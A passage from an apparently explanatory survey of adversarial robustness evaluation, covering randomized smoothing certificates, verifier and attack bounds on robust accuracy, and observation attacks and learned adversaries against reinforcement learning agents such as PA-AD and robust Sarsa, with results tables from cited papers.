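can change the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Setting $p_B=1-p_A$ simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.9$, it is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$.

The proof asks which classifier $f$ would suffer most when a perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. The probability of the top class then falls to

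$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, a perturbation of 0.2 could lower the probability from 90% to about 68% at worst, so the vote would not change.

The argument requires no assumptions about $f$, so the network can have any size and its gradients are irrelevant. But the certificate applies only to the vote $g$, not to $f$ on its own, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy $g$.

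The certificate also holds only with high probability, because the evaluator estimates $p_A$ from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of each image to choose the class and 10,000 more to calculate a lower confidence limit for $p_A$, with a failure probability of 0.001. The classifier abstains if the limit is below one half. Over 10,000 images, this procedure could produce about ten false certificates on average.

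CLEVER also relies on sampling, but it estimates a maximum, which a single rare point can determine. Smoothing estimates a frequency, which rare points barely affect, so the evaluator can calculate the risk of error. Smoothing takes 10,100 forward passes per image, roughly as many as AutoAttack needs for an image on which all its attacks fail. The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower confidence limit is about 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80 at $\sigma=0.25$.

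More noise allows larger radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These L2 radii give little protection against L-infinity perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.25 covers all L-infinity perturbations of size up to about 1.2/255, far below the usual budget of 8/255.

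### Enclosing the true value

A certificate gives a lower limit on a network's robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper limit. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). At a budget of 0.3, a verifier had proved robustness on 93.32% of the test images, and AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy on the test set therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points, with only 64 of the 10,000 images undecided. The developers' own attack had left 96.38% correctly classified, which would have given a range of 3.06 points.

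*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the accuracy left by an attack in the same way, as a ceiling on what complete verification could certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma give both limits for their networks with certified training:

| Dataset and budget | Proved | Left by AutoAttack | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 |
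| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 |

A complete verifier can supply both the lower and upper limits on robust accuracy by itself, because it proves each image robust, finds a counterexample, or leaves the image undecided. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network for which α,β-CROWN proved 35.49% of images robust at 8/255 and timed out on 1.34%, so its robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. Such precision takes a lot of computing time. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit, and those attempts alone would take about 35 days if run one after another.

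A narrow range does not mean that a network is especially robust. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that α,β-CROWN could not verify kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while its certified counterpart kept 36.69%. Without an attack, their accuracies were 73.55% and 53.69%. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz design, has a higher proved accuracy of 40.39%, but the leading network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% under AutoAttack. For SortNet to be the more robust of the two, AutoAttack would have to overestimate the leader's accuracy by more than 33 points.

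That seems very unlikely, but the narrow ranges in the table can't rule it out. They show that AutoAttack missed few adversarial examples on networks trained to be easy to verify, and those networks may also be easier to attack accurately.

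## Attacking a reinforcement learning agent one observation at a time

A classifier gives one answer per image, and a known label shows whether the answer is right. A reinforcement learning agent acts hundreds or thousands of times with no list of correct actions, and it is judged only by the overall outcome. An attack can therefore change many of the agent's actions without affecting the outcome much, or ruin it by changing only a few.

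At each time step, the environment is in a state $s$, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot. The agent receives an observation of that state and chooses an action $a$, such as a torque for each joint. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is a neural network that gives the probability of each action. The return is the total reward over an episode. The action-value function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Many training methods fit a second network, the critic, to estimate this function.

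An evaluator reports the agent's average return under attack instead of robust accuracy. Like robust accuracy, this is an upper estimate, because a better attack might lower it.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the usual threat model. An adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false observation $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$. The agent acts on the false observation, but the environment still responds to the true state. If $p$ is the probability of each next state $s'$ and $R$ the reward, the expected return under attack is

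$$\tilde V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

The adversary changes only the observations the policy receives, so it can do harm only by causing the agent to choose bad actions. The set of allowed observations is usually an L-infinity ball around the true state. For robots, the evaluator first divides each sensor reading by its standard deviation, so a budget of 0.075 lets every reading change by up to 7.5% of its standard deviation.

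Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. The second action earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and the first action earns a reward of 1 in the other two. Any other choice earns nothing. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the best policy has a value of $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. It shows the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in either of the others. The best policy then picks the wrong action every time, and its value drops to 0. A policy that acts at random ignores its observations, so its value is 50 with or without the attack.

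Robustness can also depend on where an episode starts. A policy that always takes the first action is immune to the adversary too, and its value is 100 starting from the second or third state but 0 from the first. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that sometimes no policy is best in every state under the strongest adversary.

They also prove that an attack can do only limited damage to a policy whose actions hardly change within the budget:

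$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\le\alpha\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

$V$ is the value without an attack, and $D_{TV}$ measures the difference between two distributions, from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones that never overlap. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, but the value can fall by at most 100, so the bound is informative only if $D_{TV}$ stays below about 0.005. The bound is more useful as a reason to train policies whose actions stay steady and to design attacks that change those actions.

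Finding the adversary that minimises the return is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacks below avoid solving it by perturbing each observation separately.

### FGSM and PGD on the chosen action

An agent with a few discrete actions, such as the joystick moves in an Atari video game, works much like a classifier. A deep Q-network, or DQN, computes a value for each action and takes the one with the highest value. In 2017, Huang and colleagues attacked Atari agents with FGSM, using the action the agent would have chosen without the attack as the correct label.

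Zhang and colleagues did the same with PGD, treating the action values as logits in a cross-entropy loss. They used ten steps, an L-infinity budget of 1/255 and 50 episodes per game. The attack lowered a standard agent's score from 21 to −21 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. They also trained agents with a penalty that applied whenever a perturbation could change the top action. Under attack, an agent trained this way kept its score of 21 in Pong and scored 1,232 in BankHeist. Raising the number of PGD steps to 50 did not lower either score.

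A verifier can also certify an action by propagating bounds through the layers to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the agent's choice in a given state. For the agents with this extra training, Zhang and colleagues certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. Certifying every action in an episode also certifies the return, but only for that starting condition. Uncertified actions make the return much harder to certify, because 20 uncertified steps with three possible actions at each leave about 3.5 billion sequences to check.

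Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, used the Carlini-Wagner attack to change the actions of agents of this kind within the same budget of 1/255, and concludes that the attack overcomes the certified defence. For RoadRunner, the changed actions are consistent with the certificates, since more than half of the actions had none. For Freeway, a valid certificate would rule out any such change, so Korkmaz probably attacked agents other than the fully certified ones. The result is still a useful warning about relying on PGD alone, but it concerns changed actions, which do not necessarily lower the return.

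### Why the target matters

Attacks that only try to change the agent's chosen action are untargeted, because any other action counts as a success. This is the right test for a classifier, since every wrong label is an error, but some of an agent's wrong actions are nearly as good as the right one while others are disastrous.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying et al., 2021) gives an example on a grid with two exits, one with a reward of +1 and the other with a reward of −1. To reach either exit, the agent has to pass through the same square and move right from it. An untargeted attack pushes the agent away from that move, which keeps it from both exits. A targeted attack can let the agent move right and misdirect it later.

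They also state that targeted attacks can produce every behaviour that untargeted ones can, given a suitable budget and choice of targets. The proof assumes no limit on the perturbation, so a targeted attack can make the agent follow any policy. With a small budget, an attack may be able to cause a mildly harmful action but not the worst one, so targeted attacks aren't guaranteed to do better than untargeted ones.

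Researchers have chosen targets in several ways. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes one early attack that lures the agent to a state chosen in advance. Another uses a loss aimed at the worst discrete action, which it found more effectively than FGSM did. Qiaoben and colleagues train a second policy to earn the lowest possible return, then use PGD to make the agent imitate it. Against a DQN agent in Space Invaders, this attack reduced the score from 509 to 0, while the best untargeted attack reduced it to 79.5. Against an agent trained with another method, the targeted attack left a score of 166 and the untargeted attack 172, but this difference is negligible because the scores are averages over only five episodes.

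In their results for an agent trained with A2C, the untargeted attack in the style of Huang and colleagues left a lower score with FGSM than with ten-step PGD in three of four games. In Qbert, the score was 193 with FGSM and 412 with PGD. This would suggest masked gradients in a classifier, but in an agent it may only mean that the loss is a poor guide to the return. Once the action has changed, further PGD steps make the network more confident in the new action without making that action any worse.

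### Three attacks on continuous control

A robot's torques can take any value, so there is no single top action for an attack to displace. The critic attack, by Pattanaik and colleagues, uses the critic to look for a harmful action. Starting from the true state $s^0$, it repeats

$$s^{k+1}=s^k-\eta\,\operatorname{proj}\big[\nabla_{s^k}Q(s^0,\pi(s^k))\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\operatorname{proj}$ keeps the observation within the budget. The gradient runs back from the critic through the action to the observation. The critic's first input stays at $s^0$ because the robot is still in that state. The original version also put the perturbed observation there, and Zhang and colleagues found that correcting this made the attack more successful.

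The maximal action difference attack, or MAD, needs no critic. It maximises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, between the agent's actions with and without the perturbation. Many policies for robots output a mean action $\mu(s)$ and add normally distributed noise with a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Maximising the divergence then amounts to

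$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big).$$

The divergence has its minimum, zero, at the true state, so its gradient there is also zero. PGD started from the clean observation would never move, just as rounding kept it from moving earlier. Here the loss causes the problem, not the policy, and a small random displacement is enough to fix it. Zhang and colleagues add random noise at every step.

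MAD is an untargeted attack. It looks for the largest change in the action, whether or not that change is harmful.

The robust Sarsa attack works like the critic attack but trains its own critic first. Sarsa is a standard way to estimate $Q^\pi$ by watching a fixed policy act. The attacker collects the state, action and reward at each step, with the next state $s'$ and next action $a'$, and minimises

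$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2.$$

The first sum makes the values consistent with the rewards. The second penalises a critic whose value changes sharply when the action changes slightly. Here $B(a_i)$ is a small region around the action, for example of radius 0.05.

### When the critic's gradient misleads

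The critic attack can fail on a fragile agent for much the same reason that PGD fails on a classifier with masked gradients. Here the bad gradient can come from the critic, which isn't part of the deployed agent, so replacing the critic may make a failed attack succeed without changing the agent.

Suppose an agent's action is 0.50 and the attack can move it anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. The true value is 100 at 0.50, 90 at 0.40 and only 40 at 0.60. A slightly inaccurate critic's estimate might rise to 101 at 0.51 before it falls. The critic's gradient at 0.50 then wrongly indicates that a higher action is better, so the attack lowers the action to 0.40. This reduces the true value by 10, whereas raising the action to 0.60 would have reduced it by 60. MAD would do no better than chance, because 0.40 and 0.60 are equally far from 0.50.

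Such errors seem especially likely to matter with DDPG. It trains a deterministic policy to maximise the critic's value, so the critic should be nearly flat around the agent's own action, and a small error can determine the gradient's direction. The penalty in robust Sarsa discourages narrow bumps in the critic while preserving its broader trend. Too large a penalty would flatten the trend as well, so Zhang and colleagues train critics with several values of $\lambda$ and keep the critic whose attack lowers the return most.

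PPO, another popular training method, poses a different problem because its critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state, not of an action. An attack that minimises $V(\hat s)$ finds an observation to which the critic assigns a low value, but the agent's response to that observation may still be sensible in the true state.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty by running the attack with and without it. On a standard PPO agent in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the return was 2,757 with a plain Sarsa critic and 779 with a robust one. (The budget for the 779 result is listed as 0.05 in the comparison and 0.075 in the main results, so one of the two is probably a misprint.) The contrast was clearest for a DDPG agent that balances a pole, attacked with a budget of 0.3. Its return stayed at the full 1,000 under random noise, the critic attack, MAD and plain Sarsa, but fell to 92 under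 robust Sarsa.

The penalty did not always strengthen the attack. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with arms, the attack reduced the agent's return to 716 with the plain critic but only to 1,036 with the robust one. The lowest return for this agent under the five attacks in the paper's main results was 884, so those results overstated its robustness compared with the plain-critic attack in the appendix.

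### How the verdict changes with the attack

The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' average returns over 50 episodes. Walker2d is a two-legged robot. Their defence, SA-PPO, adds a penalty to PPO for the largest change in the action distribution that a perturbation within the budget can cause.

| Robot and budget | Agent | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
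| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,523 | 3,080 | 3,666 | 2,997 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,912 | 4,895 | 5,019 | 4,756 | 2,606 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,587 | 6,586 | 6,201 |

The standard PPO agent for Walker2d kept more than 96% of its return under each of the first three attacks but only 20% under robust Sarsa. An evaluator who had not run robust Sarsa would have judged the agent almost perfectly robust.

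On Hopper, random noise lowered SA-PPO's return by 443, while the critic attack raised it by 143. Random noise doing more damage than a gradient attack is another classic warning sign. The most likely cause here is the unsuitable loss, since this critic attack minimises $V(\hat s)$.

Adversarial training, the usual benchmark among defences for classifiers, performed poorly. A PPO agent trained under the critic attack at every step scored 6 on Hopper even when it was not being attacked. The critic attack is weak, so this result is little evidence of how adversarial training would perform with a stronger attack.

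Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared more defences, including their own method, BAR-PPO. They trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median agent's results, again over 50 episodes. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner.

| Robot and budget | Agent | No attack | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
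| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,081 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,518 | 3,662 | 3,045 | 1,407 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 | 3,706 | 2,558 | 1,307 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | WocaR-PPO | 3,629 | 3,657 | 3,150 | 1,171 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | BAR-PPO | 3,684 | 3,678 | 3,437 | 1,340 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | PPO | 5,048 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 4,780 | 5,035 | 3,759 | 2,727 |
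| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | RADIAL-PPO | 4,739 | 4,546 | 2,961 | 1,327 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | WocaR-PPO | 4,723 | 4,846 | 4,543 | 3,302 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | BAR-PPO | 4,837 | 4,803 | 4,729 | 4,265 |

On Hopper, a different agent does best under each attack: RADIAL-PPO under the critic attack, BAR-PPO under MAD, and SA-PPO under robust Sarsa. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL-PPO's lead over standard PPO shrinks from 1,265 under the critic attack to 278 under robust Sarsa. The smaller lead could be due to chance, because RADIAL-PPO's returns under robust Sarsa had a standard deviation of 1,112 over 50 episodes, or a standard error of about 157. Trained adversaries lowered many of these returns further.

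Robust Sarsa is not always the strongest of the three attacks either. Qiaoben and colleagues attacked another standard PPO agent on Hopper with a budget of 0.07, over 50 episodes. The agent's return was 3,290 without an attack, 2,808 under robust Sarsa, 2,090 under the critic attack and 1,869 under MAD. In the same study, robust Sarsa was by far the strongest attack on HalfCheetah, where it reduced the return to 339. Robust Sarsa depends on how well its critic has learned, so a high return under this attack may only mean that the critic was poor. An evaluator should train several critics, run all three attacks and report the lowest return.

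### Masked gradients in policies

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses "gradient-masked" to describe an attack that learns a mask over the agent's inputs and perturbs the most important ones more strongly, not gradients that hide adversarial examples. The mask is less selective than the name suggests. By the published formula, the important inputs receive between 50% and 73% of the perturbation budget and the others receive the rest, so no input moves by the full amount allowed.

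Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, tested for gradient masking in the original sense. They trained image classifiers as one-step policies, in which the image is the state, the label is the action and a correct label earns a reward of 1. During training, each network picked half of its labels at random. The researchers compared these networks with ordinary classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10.

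Under PGD, the policy kept 55.8% accuracy and the ordinary classifier 5.0%. Their accuracies were 16.7% and 15.4% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 12.0% and 11.6% under Square Attack. Accuracies can safely be compared only within one attack, because the PGD budget was an L2 norm of 7, about four times the largest L2 norm possible at 8/255, and the other attacks probably had smaller budgets. A transfer attack using adversarial images made on the ordinary network reduced the policy's accuracy to 8.3%, more than 47 points below its accuracy under white-box PGD.

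The gap arose because successive PGD gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network but about −0.2 on the policy, where each step partly undid the one before. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial examples still exist, but they call the disruption a "complementary robustness mechanism" because it seemed to help when they added adversarial training. The adversarially trained policy kept 32.4% under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for an adversarially trained ordinary classifier. Masking alone can't produce that gain, since Square Attack uses no gradients. But the policies were trained for 2,000 epochs and the ordinary classifiers for 100, so the longer training may account for some of it.

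This result suggests that training by reward can mask gradients even without a deliberate defence. These networks make a single decision, so it does not show that robot policies have masked gradients, but it is a good reason to run a gradient-free attack on control agents too. This should take little computation. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, so SPSA could estimate each gradient from about 11 random directions, or 22 queries to a small network. With ten attack steps per observation and 50 episodes of 1,000 time steps, the attack would need 11 million queries. The evaluator still has to choose what those queries measure, because estimating a critic's gradient accurately does not correct errors in the critic itself.

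## Training an adversary to find an agent's worst case

An attack that chooses each false observation separately can make an agent look more robust than it is, even if the attack optimizes each choice perfectly, because some of the worst outcomes require two or more well-timed false observations.

Suppose an agent earns 5 at each of two steps, for an undisturbed return of 10. At the first step, an attacker can make it either brake or turn. Braking loses the first 5, and no later disturbance can do further harm, so the return is 5. Turning loses nothing immediately, but it leads to a state where a second disturbance changes the second reward from 5 to −10, so the return is −5.

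| Action at the first step | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5 | 5 |
| Turn | 10 | −5 |

The critic attack and robust Sarsa both use a critic that estimates returns for the undisturbed agent, shown in the middle column. They therefore choose braking, which leaves a return of 5, although the attacker could have forced −5. Their mistake is to assume that the attack will stop. A more accurate critic would not fix this, because the values in the middle column are already correct. MAD considers only how much the action changes, so it does not favour turning either. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, prove that attacks of all these kinds can miss the worst case even when they optimise their own objectives perfectly.

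### The best adversary for a fixed agent

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, use the fact that finding the worst sequence of false observations for a fixed agent is a reinforcement learning problem in its own right. The adversary sees the true state $s$, its action is the false observation $\hat s$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent becomes part of the adversary's environment, so the probability of the next state is

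$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

The lowest value that the adversary can force on the agent then satisfies

$$W(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma W(s')\big].$$

The important difference from the critic attack is the final term, $W(s')$, which assumes that the attack continues. In the example, the lowest value is −10 after turning and 5 after braking. Adding the first reward gives $5-10=-5$ for turning and $0+5=5$ for braking, so the adversary makes the agent turn.

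Under mild conditions, one adversary is the worst from every starting state in a problem like this. The equation assumes that the agent's policy depends only on its current observation. If the agent has memory, the adversary needs memory too, and Zhang and colleagues used an adversary with memory when they attacked such agents.

They also show that an agent can be fragile without any fault in a neural network. Their example agent walks through a grid towards a target, looking up its actions in an exact table. An adversary that can shift the agent's observed position by one square can keep it away from the target and repeatedly lead it into a trap. A policy that also uses earlier observations and actions can almost eliminate the effect.

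For larger problems, the adversary is a neural network. At each step it outputs a change to every sensor reading, which the attack clips to the perturbation budget. The agent acts on the result, and an ordinary training method such as PPO updates the adversary. Training the adversary requires running the agent but not computing the agent's gradients, so masked gradients in the agent cannot mislead the attack directly. The adversary still has to learn by trial and error, which can fail for other reasons.

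### Learned adversaries against simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues compared learned adversaries with earlier attacks on standard PPO agents and on SA-PPO agents, whose training penalises large changes in the action. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. Ant is a four-legged robot with 111 sensor readings.

| Robot and budget | Agent | No attack | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
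|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 3,789 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,875 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant, 0.15 | PPO | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,805 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
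| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | PPO | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,589 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The learned adversary produced the lowest return in every row. Robust Sarsa made the standard Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop moving, while the learned adversary made them run backwards. The SA-PPO agent on Walker2d kept 85% of its undisturbed return under robust Sarsa and 65% under the learned adversary.

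Planning ahead may not explain the whole difference, because the learned attack also had a wider search. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings and reported the strongest, whereas they trained 30 critics for robust Sarsa.

Choosing the lowest of many results also introduces a bias, which could push the reported return below the true worst case. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 500, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 71. Among 150 equally strong adversaries, the lowest average would typically be about 190 below their true mean return. An evaluator should therefore pick the strongest adversary on one set of episodes and report its result on a new set.

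### PA-AD: choosing the harm and computing the perturbation

A learned adversary has to output one number for every number in the observation. That is 11 numbers for Hopper but thousands for an Atari image, which makes learning by trial and error very slow. But an Atari game has at most 18 actions, and a false observation affects the return only through the action it causes. PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues, therefore learns which actions to cause and uses a gradient attack to compute the pixel changes.

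It has two parts, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning and an "actor" that needs no training. When the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, each step works as follows:

1. The director looks at the true state and chooses a target action $\hat a$.
2. The actor looks for the observation within the budget that maximises $\pi(\hat a\mid\tilde s)-\max_{a\ne\hat a}\pi(a\mid\tilde s)$, much as a targeted attack on a classifier would.
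3. The agent acts on this observation.
4. The director receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed and updates its policy.

In the two-step example, the director would learn to choose a turn as the agent's action, and the actor would compute the perturbation that causes it. If the agent samples its actions from a distribution, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. For a robot, the director chooses target torques, and the actor brings the agent's torques as close to them as possible.

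Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, combined with an actor that solves its problem exactly, forms an optimal adversary. In practice, the actor follows the agent's gradients, so it may fail if those gradients are masked. The slower adversary that outputs whole observations does not have this weakness, so there is good reason to run both.

The gain was largest on Atari games, where both adversaries trained for the same number of steps. On Pong, a DQN agent scored 21 without an attack, 20 under the ordinary learned adversary and −21, the lowest possible score, under PA-AD. On RoadRunner, the scores were 46,278, 43,615 and 0. The budget on Pong was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of one brightness level. An ordinary image file could not store such a small change, so the result is better evidence about the network than about realistic attacks on a camera.

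Against the standard robot agents, PA-AD reduced the return on Ant to −2,580, compared with −872 for the ordinary learned adversary. It was also stronger on Hopper and Walker2d, but weaker on HalfCheetah, where it reduced the return to −356 and the ordinary adversary reduced it to −660.

Training one adversary can take about as long as training the agent. Sun and colleagues trained the Atari adversaries for 5 million frames against DQN agents trained for 6 million, and for 10 million frames against A2C agents trained for the same number. On the robots, they trained 50 adversaries and reported the strongest. PA-AD also runs a small optimisation at every step, but they report that it converged faster than the ordinary learned adversary and took less time overall.

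### Training the agent and the adversary in turn

A learned adversary can also be used to train an agent. In alternating training, Zhang and colleagues update the adversary with the agent fixed, then update the agent with the adversary fixed, and repeat. With the adversary fixed, the agent can no longer tell its exact state from one observation, so they also tried agents with an LSTM, a type of network with a memory.

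On Ant, the lowest return under any of Zhang and colleagues' attacks was 33 for alternating training without a memory and 716 with one. Adding SA-PPO's penalty to the version with a memory raised its lowest return to 3,765, compared with 2,511 for SA-PPO alone. An older form of adversarial training, which used the critic attack, had a lowest return of −672, so the strength of the adversary used in training matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues also write that alternating training without a memory outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their results it scored lower on both, with 976 against 1,076 on Hopper and 2,213 against 2,908 on Walker2d.

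Sun and colleagues attacked the combined version with PA-AD and then trained new agents in alternation with PA-AD itself:

| Robot | Agent's training | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | Alternating | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | Alternating with PA-AD | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
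| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | Alternating | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | Alternating with PA-AD | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | Alternating | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | Alternating with PA-AD | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The Ant agent from alternating training seemed to keep 70% of its return in the worst case, but PA-AD left it with 4%. Training with PA-AD helped on all three robots, though on Hopper the lowest return rose only from 1,232 to 1,529. Sun and colleagues rank agents by their average return across five attacks, which hides the worst failures. For example, SA-PPO averages 2,855 on Ant, even though PA-AD reduces its return to −1,296.

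An adversary can also be too strong to learn from. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. If the attack makes crossing impossible, the agent never reaches the reward and doesn't learn how to cope with the attack. They therefore limit the attack so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case return and the undisturbed return remains achievable. If those returns are −5 and 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, an agent that adapts to the attack must still be able to earn at least $-5+0.6\times15=4$. They estimate how strong the attack can be in each state with a critic that takes the size of the perturbation as an input.

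Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with three training seeds. Agents trained against one fixed perturbation size were robust near that size but not at much smaller or larger ones. Agents trained with $\alpha=0.6$ had higher returns across the whole range, and also did better than agents trained on random sizes. An evaluator should therefore test an agent at several perturbation sizes, including some that its developers did not train on. The main comparison used the same critic-based attack for training and testing, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would hold against a learned adversary. A reward-preserving attack is not a worst-case test, because it is designed to let the agent still earn reward.

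### Spotting an under-trained adversary

An adversary that has learned little behaves like random noise, which makes the agent look robust. This happened on the Atari game Breakout, where an A2C agent that scored 356 points without an attack still scored 353 against the ordinary learned adversary, but only 44 against PA-AD. The theoretical optimality result doesn't rule out this problem because it applies to the best adversary, which training may not find.

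The easiest way to check a learned adversary is to run the single-observation attacks as well. No attack can beat an optimal adversary, so if one of them leaves the agent with a clearly lower return, the learned adversary is not optimal. In the full results by Zhang and colleagues, robust Sarsa beat the learned adversary on five of 28 agents, though some of these differences could be due to chance. On Walker2d, however, the agent from alternating training had a return of 3,239 under robust Sarsa and 3,663 under the learned adversary, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. PA-AD later reduced the same agent's return to 1,224, so both earlier figures greatly overestimated its worst-case return.

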